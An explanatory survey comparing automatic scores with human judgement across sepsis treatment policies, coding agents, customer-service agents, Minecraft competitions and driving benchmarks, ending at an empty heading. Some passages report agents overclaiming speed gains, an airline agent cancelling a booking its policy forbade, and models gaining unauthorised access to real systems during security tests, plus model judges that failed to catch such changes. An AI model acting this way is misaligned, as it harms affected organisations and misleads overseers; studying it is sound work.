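Some of the AI Clinician's developers later checked its safety without relying on an estimated return. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, then counted how often doctors' recorded decisions and the policy's recommendations met each definition. The table gives the doctors' results.

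| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Adequate blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 37.4% |

Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079, about 6 per cent fewer. It did better on three hazards, and there was no significant difference on another, the third listed in the table.

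Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a number they chose by trial and error. Unsafe recommendations fell to 18,929, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors' total. The policy's estimated return fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because the new reward function subtracts penalties. The doctors' estimated return was about 0. The researchers concluded that the policy had become safer with little loss of performance.

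The safety counts are more believable than the returns. If survival is worth 100 and death −100, as in the original AI Clinician, a return of 99.5 means that almost nobody dies, which is hard to believe for a change in two treatments. Researchers can count hazards by looking only at what the policy recommends in each recorded situation, but the counts don't show what would have happened to the patients.

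The safety rules may also make the doctors look worse than they were. Festor and colleagues note that some patients were probably near the end of life, and that others may have needed high blood pressure because of bleeding around the brain. Doctors also seemed more willing to tolerate low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. A doctor could therefore have a good reason to reject advice that the rules classify as safe.

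### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how doctors respond to such advice by putting 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses and then saw recommendations supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made them unsafe in two of the six cases by recommending extreme doses. The physicians then said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give its dose automatically.

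The physicians stopped 83 per cent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the 152 safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Two junior physicians changed their minds and let unsafe recommendations through when the nurse argued against their decisions.

Physicians were clearly good at recognising extreme doses, but their rejections were a less reliable sign of danger. By these percentages, they rejected about 63 unsafe recommendations and 44 safe ones, so roughly four in ten of the rejected recommendations were safe. A third of all recommendations in the study were unsafe. If only one in 20 were unsafe and physicians rejected safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates as before, about 87 per cent of the recommendations they rejected would be safe.

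"Safe" here meant only that the dose was not extreme, so physicians could reasonably prefer another one. Their own first choices varied widely, even when they had identical information about a patient. Many rejections of safe advice may therefore be the same kind of disagreement that doctors have with one another.

### Could the policy be right?

A policy that always agreed with doctors could not improve on them. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) explains that imitating doctors reproduces current practice, while pursuing better outcomes can lead to treatments that researchers can't verify from the records. Researchers still use agreement as a score. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often its policy chooses the clinician's treatment, alongside measures of policy quality and safety.

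Festor and colleagues describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system gives better advice than doctors on average but is sometimes wrong, and doctors can't tell which advice to trust. Unfamiliar behaviour has turned out to be better in other fields, such as the game of Go, so a doctor's surprise alone doesn't show that a policy is wrong.

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) make the strongest recent case for a learned policy in sepsis in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, known as OVISS. They trained a policy to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. In records of 10,217 patients from other datasets, the policy recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. The policy had a higher estimated return than the doctors' decisions, and the odds of dying in hospital were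 19 per cent lower when care matched its recommendations.

These patients came from 227 hospitals, which makes the result more persuasive than one from a single set of records. But the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or gave equal weight to each part of the reward. An unrecorded factor could also explain the link if it raised both the chance of following the advice and the risk of death by somewhat more than 45 per cent.

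Clinicians were cautious about OVISS but did not dismiss it. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, describes the benefit as larger than earlier trials would suggest, but calls it plausible that timing matters. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah said OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

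A randomised trial, VASSPR, tests part of the idea. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, hospitals alternate between guidelines that recommend starting vasopressin at a lower or higher norepinephrine dose, and researchers compare deaths within 28 days. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 31, 2026. A benefit from the lower threshold would support starting vasopressin earlier, but not necessarily the learned policy, which also depends on factors such as organ failure and the time since shock began.

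Expert ratings alone can't establish whether the clinicians or the policy is right. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is a protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test" of a system that assists with ventilators. If such a test gives higher scores to advice that looks like a clinician's, a policy that improves on clinicians could fail it.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on disagreement. The researchers first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions to make with different kinds of AI advice.

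Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time. Always following the advice would have led them to the optimal treatment only 31.8 per cent of the time, so they were often right to reject it in these cases. The system was already known to perform poorly on cases of this kind, and the result depends on the researchers' standard for an optimal treatment. The poor advice still seems to have been useful, since physicians who saw less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment only 42.9 per cent of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a definite recommendation, even a weak one, prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

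## Do human reviewers accept the work of software agents that pass automatic checks?

People who review software can read an agent's code, run it and send it back before anyone relies on it, whereas doctors usually have to judge a learned treatment policy without seeing it used. Researchers can therefore compare a software reviewer's verdict with an automatic score for the same work.

The agents here are language models that read a request, edit files and run commands. In an open-source project, an agent submits its change as a pull request, which maintainers can merge (accept into the project) or reject. The usual automatic check is a set of tests, small programs that run the new code and compare its output with the correct output.

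### Tests in place of return

Test results serve much the same purpose as return. Researchers use them to compare agents, and developers use similar scores as the reward in training. For example, an agent might get 1 point if its code passes every test and 0 otherwise. Tests cover only what somebody thought to check, so they can go wrong in the same ways as a reward function for driving.

The parallel is loose in some respects. A car's return adds up rewards for every step, whereas tests usually check only the finished code, not what the agent did along the way. Every passing submission also gets the same score, so reviewers have no ranking to reverse, and their disagreement with the tests is measured by the share of passing work they reject. A rejection is also a much milder verdict than a safety rating of 1 out of 5, because the maintainer may only want clearer documentation.

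### Fifteen submissions, none ready to merge

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described a small comparison of automatic tests and human reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, took 18 real tasks that maintainers of two large open-source projects had completed in 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted the same tasks. The agent never saw the tests, which came from the maintainers' own solutions.

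The agent's code passed all the tests in 38 per cent of runs. The researchers reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a submission, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests.

All four submissions that passed the automatic tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, three had problems such as bad formatting, and two had other faults, such as code that was hard to read. Only one got the main function of the task wrong, compared with all 11 submissions that failed the tests. The other faults were about as common in both groups. The test results were therefore a fair guide to whether the code worked, but showed almost nothing about the quality of the rest of the submission.

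A yes-or-no verdict understates the value of these submissions. A 26-minute repair is about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the whole task, so an agent's rejected work might still save time. But the repair times are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. Both projects also have very high standards for documentation and formatting, higher than many software teams would require.

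### Maintainers who did not know the author

The same organisation published a larger study in March 2026, this time with four active maintainers of the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest as reviewers. They assessed 296 submissions by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The submissions covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems.

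The researchers did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each submission, although the style may sometimes have given it away. To find out how strict the maintainers were, the researchers also sent them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these.

Some rejections of AI work must therefore reflect the reviewer's taste or mood. The researchers allowed for this with a simple adjustment:

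adjusted score = share of tasks with accepted work / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's work on 34 per cent of tasks, its adjusted score is 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the submissions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, they accepted between a third and a half of those submissions. Across the five models, the adjusted score averaged 24 percentage points below the test score.

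The gap remains even when near misses count as successes. The maintainers also rated how close each submission was to being acceptable, and they put about 85 per cent of the human solutions at least 80 per cent of the way there. When the researchers counted every AI submission that passed the tests and was rated above 80 per cent as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

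The earlier result of no acceptances fits these figures quite well. If maintainers accept 40 per cent of passing submissions, the chance that they reject four in a row is 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent. The March study also used a more lenient standard, because the researchers asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that all four earlier submissions had.

The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. When the maintainers looked at failed submissions for 27 tasks, they found that this had happened in only one. A failed test was therefore good evidence against a submission, while a pass was much weaker evidence in its favour.

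### Broken code and untidy code

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some submissions did not solve the problem or had bugs, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were poorly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

If a submission passes the tests but doesn't work, the tests are inadequate, because they are meant to check that code works. They aren't meant to measure style, just as a driving reward based on progress isn't meant to measure comfort. Broken behaviour matters far more for safety than poor style. A change that introduces an unnoticed fault in another part of a program can cause harm as soon as people use it, while a long-winded change mostly wastes the next programmer's time. Style still affects safety somewhat, since people are more likely to miss a dangerous mistake in code they find hard to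 read.

The mix of these faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing submissions that did not do what they should. A higher test score therefore did not guarantee that the remaining faults were harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

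The agents had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. The rejection rate of one half is therefore best read as a rate for first drafts. The researchers think better instructions could fix many of the style problems.

### What a merge is worth

Maintainers can also accept work they should have rejected. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes that six coding agents made to try to speed up open-source software. Maintainers merged 57 per cent of the changes they decided on, and gave no reason for 61 per cent of their rejections.

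One of the merged changes was to a calendar program that took about six seconds to find free slots. The agent reported that its version took 0.07 seconds. Within 1.1 hours, one maintainer suggested a stricter speed test and another approved the change, and nobody reported measuring the speed again.

Qi and colleagues ran 30 merged changes themselves. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three gave a smaller improvement, and nine gave no significant improvement or slowed the software down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover. For safety, these changes in behaviour are more worrying than the missing speed gains, because the maintainers had agreed only to faster software.

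Of the 23 rejected changes that the researchers could run, only six made the software as fast as the agent had claimed. This is at most weak evidence that maintainers are fairly good at picking out the changes that work, because the researchers chose the accepted and rejected changes in different ways and tested the rejected ones in a rougher pilot.

The best predictors of acceptance were the agent's record in the project and the project's record with other agents. Maintainers merged between 31 and 37 per cent of changes from agents with little past success in the project, and 70 per cent from those with the best record. Acceptance also rose from 33 to 84 per cent as the share of other agents' work that the project had previously merged increased. Relying on a track record is reasonable, but a reviewer who mostly does so provides little independent check on the change itself.

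### Newer agents and open-ended work

The March study has no models from 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since then. METR usually measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when its work was judged by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. Both figures are uncertain because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths.

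Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and their abilities were becoming harder to measure. The sixfold gap between test results and maintainers' judgments may not apply to these newer models, because it comes from short tasks and older models. The newer ones may well have improved at the things maintainers complained about.

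METR also had its staff judge some work that no test can grade. Models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and the staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 still improved on those of a year earlier, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Human ratings of this work are therefore rising too, but from a much lower starting point than test scores for code.

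Companies' own work shows a similar gap. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from OpenAI employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, for tasks agents complete 80 per cent of the time, the time horizon estimated from benchmarks is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios compare a projection from one set of tasks with measurements on another, so they can't separate the effect of human judgement from that of messier work.

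People also judge agents by choosing whether to use them. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20 per cent in early 2025, and its August 2025 comparison was partly meant to explain why. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which gave unreliable results mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Their refusal probably made the tools look less helpful than they were. It also suggests that many developers want an agent's help even if they would not merge its first draft.

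### Four ways to grade a customer-service agent

Companies that use agents often have neither tests nor enough reviewers, so they use a second language model to read what the agent did and pass or fail it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) checked whether such a model judge can replace a benchmark's built-in scoring. Agents based on two OpenAI models handled requests from simulated airline and shop customers in 2,160 episodes. The agents could change database records, such as by cancelling a booking, and had to follow a written policy.

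The built-in scoring compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent took the required actions. The model judge reads the conversation and a log of the agent's actions. The two agreed in 56.2 per cent of episodes. Since 53.4 per cent passed the built-in scoring, a judge that passed every episode would have agreed with it almost as often.

The judge was consistently lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the built-in scoring failed. It gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time when it graded an episode twice, so random error was not the problem, but such consistency does not show that a rater can find failures.

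To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague each labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic verdicts, then settled their disagreements. Im also tested a judge that had the policy document, and a simple rule that checks only whether the task required a database change and whether one happened. The percentages below concern whether the agent handled the request correctly, and are estimates for all 2,160 episodes.

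| Evaluator | Agreed with people | Passed work that people failed | Failed work that people passed | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0 of 11 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0 of 11 |
| Model judge with policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 11 of 11 |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% | 11 of 11 |

People judged about 43 per cent of episodes to be failures, so the model judge passed more than nine in ten of the episodes it should have failed. Built-in scoring was much closer to human judgement but sometimes too strict, failing about one in five of the episodes that people considered correct.

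The last column matters most for safety. In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent changed the database when it should not have. In one airline case, it cancelled a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel, then ended the conversation politely. The model judge passed all 11. The simple rule caught them all, but it would pass an agent that changed the wrong booking if the task called for some change. The rule missed 29 wrong decisions about database changes, 25 of which were changes with the wrong content or timing.

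Using a more capable OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge helped only partly. It passed six of the 11 forbidden changes when it did not have the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that people considered correct in every respect. A company could therefore make its agent look excellent or terrible by changing the judge's instructions, which is a good reason to calibrate model judges on human labels first.

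The human labels have weaknesses too. Im was one of the two labellers, and the other worked at the same organisation. They found it especially hard to agree on whether an agent had followed the policy, giving the same answer in 65 per cent of episodes at first and in 74 per cent after a meeting to clarify the criteria. None of the automatic evaluators did better on this question than always answering yes. The study mainly shows that neither people nor programs can yet judge policy compliance reliably.

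Im also tried requiring a model to approve each of the agent's changes before it reached the database. These checks did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, and in the shop they sometimes blocked valid requests. In one case, the checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message, so it missed the order status it needed, which was at character 950. The people who watched the assistive robot arm from too far away also lacked information they needed.

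### Tasks pursued by unacceptable means

Reviewers may object to how an agent pursues a task even if they would accept the result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that a model went beyond the scope of a UK AI Security Institute test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to lapses in operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

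A score for completing the task would not reveal this behaviour, and people could not read enough transcripts to find every case. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four cases. After finding the fourth among transcripts it had overlooked, it scanned a broader set of about 481 million for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The larger search found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that misses a quarter of such cases would still find all four known ones about a third of the time.

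## What happens when human judgement is the main score?

In most of the studies so far, researchers checked an automatic score against people's opinions, but other evaluations start with the opinions. The BASALT competitions had no automatic score. Waymo's driving benchmark turns experts' ratings into a formula, and in a 2026 study of rescue and kitchen agents, people judged how closely each agent had followed a written instruction.

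### Minecraft tasks without a reward function

BASALT ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Teams submitted agents for four tasks in Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building. The agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen a pair of farm animals, and build a house in the style of a village without damaging the village. Shah, Wild and colleagues (*NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, 2021) chose these tasks because they expected it to be hard to write reward functions for them. A program can check for flowing water much more easily than for a scenic picture.

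The organisers ran each agent in several test worlds and recorded videos. They showed a rater two agents attempting the same task in the same world and asked which had done it better. They then used TrueSkill to turn thousands of these choices into a score for each agent on each task, and put the four tasks on a common scale:

leaderboard score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is the agent's TrueSkill score on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' scores on that task. The minimum of 1 keeps a tiny σ from turning trivial differences into large ones when all the agents do about equally well. An agent's final score is its average over the four tasks.

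The agents are old by now, but the competitions are still useful as a test of the scoring method. These are the 2021 results for the top four teams and for a simple agent that the organisers trained to imitate human players, as reported by Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Imitation baseline |
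|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

The top three teams were well ahead of the others, but the organisers thought a second evaluation might put those three in a different order. TrueSkill's uncertainty estimate for one agent on one task was typically about 0.7. Rescaling can only shrink that figure, and averaging over four tasks roughly halves it, but the gap between first and third place was only 0.12. On the house task, all 11 entries scored between −0.12 and 0.18, so their order on that task is almost meaningless.

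The result also depended on the choice of tasks. KAIROS won because of its waterfalls, and would have come fourth if the organisers had left out the waterfall task.

During the competition, teams could follow a public leaderboard based on ratings from participants and volunteers. It had too few ratings to be reliable, and its order was completely different from the final ranking. Teams therefore had little idea whether a change had improved their agent, which they could have learned within minutes from an automatic score.

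### Which agents won

In 2022, the organisers also entered two expert human players and an agent that acts at random. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the human players scored 2.43 and 2.17, the winning team (GoUp) scored 0.73, and the random agent came last with −1.35. Raters could clearly tell good play from bad, but smaller differences, such as the 0.07 between second and third place, are harder to trust.

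The winners in both years combined learned parts with hand-written code. KAIROS trained a model on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise things like caves and animals, and a script ended the cave task once the model classified the agent as inside a cave with high confidence. GoUp also trained models to find its targets and wrote code for much of the rest.

Learning from preferences did less well, even though people's preferences decided the competition. In 2021, NotYourRL had no time to collect real preferences, so the team used simple rules to generate them. The reward function it trained picked the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time, but the team left it out because it didn't visibly improve the agent. In 2022, two teams built their methods around people's preferences, and both scored slightly below the imitation baseline. They still won research prizes, which the organisers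 had created because a team could do well on the leaderboard without advancing the research the competition was meant to encourage.

The raters also answered more specific questions, and *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) analyses their answers. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human players, but it chose worse places for them and took worse pictures. A check for whether a waterfall existed would have missed these differences.

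For the house task, one question was whether the player had harmed the village, for example by attacking villagers or damaging their homes. Each rater decided how much harm should count when choosing the better player overall, and the answer to the harm question did not enter the ranking directly. The researchers expected the random agent to do well on this question, since an agent that achieves nothing is unlikely to do much damage. Answers about harm therefore need to be read alongside answers about whether the agent did its job.

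### What the organisers learned about human raters

Before the first competition, Shah and colleagues estimated that rating one submission would cost about $100. The 2022 evaluation cost $14,849 for 3,049 comparisons of 17 agents, or a little under $5 per comparison and about $870 per agent. The 65 raters spent 273 hours on it. In 2021, the organisers finished the evaluation only about a week before the conference workshop, and they recommended allowing at least three months in future.

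In 2022 the organisers spent some of the money on improving the quality of the ratings. They recruited raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, who needed an excellent record there and had to pass a Minecraft quiz. Raters also had to explain each choice in at least 100 characters, and the organisers read the explanations to weed out careless answers. The share of draws fell from 80 per cent in 2021 to between 27 and 44 per cent, depending on the task. Better agents may explain part of this drop, and Milani and colleagues note that the change of raters may too.

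The organisers expected a second evaluation to give similar but not identical results, because different people can judge the same two videos differently. They planned to deal with the variance by collecting more comparisons, but this can't correct a bias that raters share. Shah and colleagues accepted that limitation for a competition, where the aim is to satisfy the raters, but warned that in real applications somebody must check that the ratings match real-world value.

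Like Bradley-Terry scores, TrueSkill scores are relative to the other agents, so results from different years are not comparable. Including the same human players and random agent every year would make them easier to compare, as long as raters kept to similar standards.

### Expert ratings of driving plans

Waymo, a self-driving car company, collects ratings once and reuses them for every system. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark of 4,021 short recordings, which show situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of ordinary driving, such as an animal in the road or a cyclist losing control. A system receives camera images, the car's recent movements and a general direction, and plans the next five seconds of driving.

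To produce the ratings, experts first find the moment when the danger becomes visible. A separate program proposes up to 64 trajectories from that moment, and software narrows them to about a dozen that differ in speed and direction. The experts choose three, including at least one good one, and score each from 0 to 10.

Each plan starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. A plan needs at least 6 to count as safe and feasible. With these standard deductions, a plan that is unsafe and reacts too late still gets 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 and passes. The experts can deduct more when a plan has several faults, so whether a plan counts as safe depends heavily on their discretion.

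Nobody rates the plans of the systems that enter the benchmark. A formula compares each new plan with the three rated ones, three seconds and five seconds into the future. If a rated plan has s points, the new plan gets

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance between the two plans divided by the allowed distance. At speeds above about 40 km/h, the allowed distance after three seconds is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways. After five seconds it is 7.2 and 1.8 metres. The formula uses whichever direction gives the larger d. Slower cars get a smaller allowance, down to half at walking pace. A plan within the allowed distance gets all s points, and a plan at twice the distance gets a tenth of them.

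To calculate a plan's rater feedback score, the formula takes the highest of the three results at each of the two times, then averages those two results. If the average is below 4, the plan's score is 4.

### A plan that arrives half a second late

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second, about 43 km/h, when a pedestrian steps into the road. The best rated plan, with 10 points, brakes at once and stops after 18 metres. A system's plan brakes just as hard but starts half a second later, so it stops after 24 metres. The other two rated plans keep driving and are too far from the system's plan to affect its score.

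| | Rated plan | System's plan | Gap | Allowed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 18 m | 23.5 m | 5.5 m | 4 m | 10 × 0.1^0.375 ≈ 4.2 |
| After 5 seconds | 18 m | 24 m | 6 m | 7.2 m | 10 |

The system's plan gets (4.2 + 10) / 2 = 7.1. If the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the rated plan stops two metres short, while the system's plan hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. The system's plan still gets 7.1 because the formula measures only the distance between plans, not whether they cause a collision.

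The result would be the same even if the experts had rated this exact plan and given it 0, because the formula would still keep the higher result from the good plan nearby. The case is invented, so it can't show how often this happens, but the allowed distance is clearly large enough to hide the difference between a near miss and an injury.

### What a floor of 4 means

Plans far from all three rated ones get 4 points. Xu and colleagues show an example in which every rated plan turns left and the system turns right. Some minimum is reasonable because three plans can't cover every good way to drive, and a sensible plan that nobody rated shouldn't get 0. But a plan to drive into a crowd also gets 4, as does an exact copy of a plan rated 1, so plans that deserve less than 4 get the same score whether the driving is bad or catastrophic.

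The floor also limits how much a disastrous plan lowers the average score. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the best published result, 8.135, compared with 8.079 for the next best method. Replacing one of its system's average plans with a disastrous one would lower the score for that scene by 4.135 points, from 8.135 to the floor of 4. The system could therefore produce disastrous plans in an extra 1.4 per cent of scenes, or about 20 of the 1,505 in the test set, before losing its lead of 0.056. This assumes that the disasters are spread evenly over the benchmark's 11 categories of scene, which count equally. With a floor of 0, about half as many disasters would erase the lead.

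### Expert ratings and distance from the recorded route

Before this benchmark, researchers often scored a driving plan by its average distance from the route the recorded car took. That measure penalises a plan for passing an obstacle on the left if the recorded car passed it on the right, even if both are safe. Across 19 systems, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between that measure and the benchmark's score.

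Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, list both scores for 13 systems, including their own. Here are nine of them:

| System | Rater feedback score (higher is better) | Average distance from recorded route over five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| NTR, two models combined | 8.05 | 2.64 m |
| RAP | 8.04 | 2.65 m |
| Poutine | 7.99 | 2.74 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 3.57 m |
| HMVLM | 7.74 | 3.07 m |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 2.96 m |
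| Waymo's baseline | 7.53 | 3.02 m |
| DrivePI | 7.52 | 2.91 m |
| OpenEMMA | 6.32 | 4.11 m |

Over all 13 systems, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between the two scores is 0.48. The scores agree almost perfectly about the top five systems, and both rank OpenEMMA last. They rank the middle seven in nearly opposite orders, with 19 of the 21 pairs reversed. These seven differ by only about 0.3 points on the rater feedback score, and the pattern is visible only after sorting the results, so it may not hold for other systems. Still, a developer choosing among mid-ranked systems could easily pick a different one depending on which score they used.

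A disagreement between the scores does not show which is right. Xu and colleagues checked the rater feedback score by giving a system more relevant training data, more cameras and more attempts at each plan. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.39, so it responds to changes that ought to help. A more direct check would be to have experts rate the systems' own plans and see whether the score predicts their ratings.

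Neither score involves any driving. The system makes one plan and the test ends, so it never has to recover from a mistake or respond to how another driver reacts. Xu and colleagues chose this design because simulating the camera images realistically would have cost too much.

Seo and Joa also tested their method in a driving simulator. They started with a model that writes out its reasoning before planning, and their method adjusts how strongly that reasoning influences the plan. In 300 simulated scenes, it reduced collisions that were the car's fault from 13 to 7, and a version trained for Waymo's benchmark also raised the rater feedback score. Simply halving the influence of the reasoning reduced collisions from 13 to 10 but slightly lowered the rater feedback score, from 8.24 to 8.21 on a set of 358 scenes. These last two changes are small enough to be chance and were measured on different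 scenes, but counting simulated crashes is still a useful check because the rater feedback score doesn't measure them.

Developers have also begun to train on the rater feedback score. Poutine used it as a reward and scores higher on it than AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded route. The two systems also differ in their training data, so the reward may explain only part of the gap. When a system is trained this way, expert judgement becomes a reward function, and the agent can exploit the score's wide allowances and its floor as it could exploit flaws in any other reward function.

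### Following a written instruction

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to do a task in a particular way. In a simulated rescue, an agent had to deliver all the supplies, finish one type before starting the next, and avoid hazardous zones while carrying anything. In a simulated kitchen, it had to make a salad, chopping the vegetables in a given order.

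A language model turned each instruction into reward functions in two ways. The "flat" version rewards an action based only on the current situation, so the reward can't depend directly on what the agent delivered last. The "hierarchical" version has one reward for choosing the next part of the job, which can depend on the previous part, and another for how the agent carries it out. The researchers trained agents on both versions and discarded any that failed to complete the task.

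Thirty people recruited online, half for each setting, then watched videos of the remaining agents without knowing how the researchers had trained them. They rated each agent from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the instruction.

| What people rated | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finishing one type of supplies first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue: following the instruction overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
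| Kitchen: chopping in the right order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

Task completion would not have shown any of these differences, since every agent in the videos had completed its task. Task return would not have shown them either. If the totals that Qian and colleagues report are simple sums, the flat rescue agents earned about 78.4 points for the task and the hierarchical ones about 78.0. These returns are practically equal, but people's ratings of the two differed by more than one point out of five.

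The researchers also trained five rescue agents on the task reward alone, without the instruction. By the same calculation, these agents earned slightly more for the task, about 79.0, but only one finished each type of supplies before starting the next, and none avoided the hazardous zones as well as it could have. This shows that an agent can ignore a hazard without doing worse on its main task, but nobody rated these five agents, so they are not a full example of high return and low ratings.

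People rated the flat and hierarchical agents similarly on safety. Even a flat reward function can express "avoid this zone while carrying something", because the current situation includes both the agent's location and whether it is carrying something. The hierarchical agents' higher overall rating therefore came mainly from the order of deliveries. An evaluator who read only the overall rating might wrongly conclude that the hierarchical method had made the agents much safer.

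The ratings closely matched a hand-coded check when it was easy to see whether an agent had followed the instruction. In the rescue, the check found that 77 per cent of the hierarchical agents had followed the delivery order perfectly, and the same share got a 5 from every rater. In the kitchen, 93 per cent passed the check perfectly and 71 per cent got a 5 from every rater. People were therefore a reasonable substitute for the coded check here, but they judged only whether agents obeyed the instruction, not whether it was a good one.

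### Cost, repeatability and safety failures

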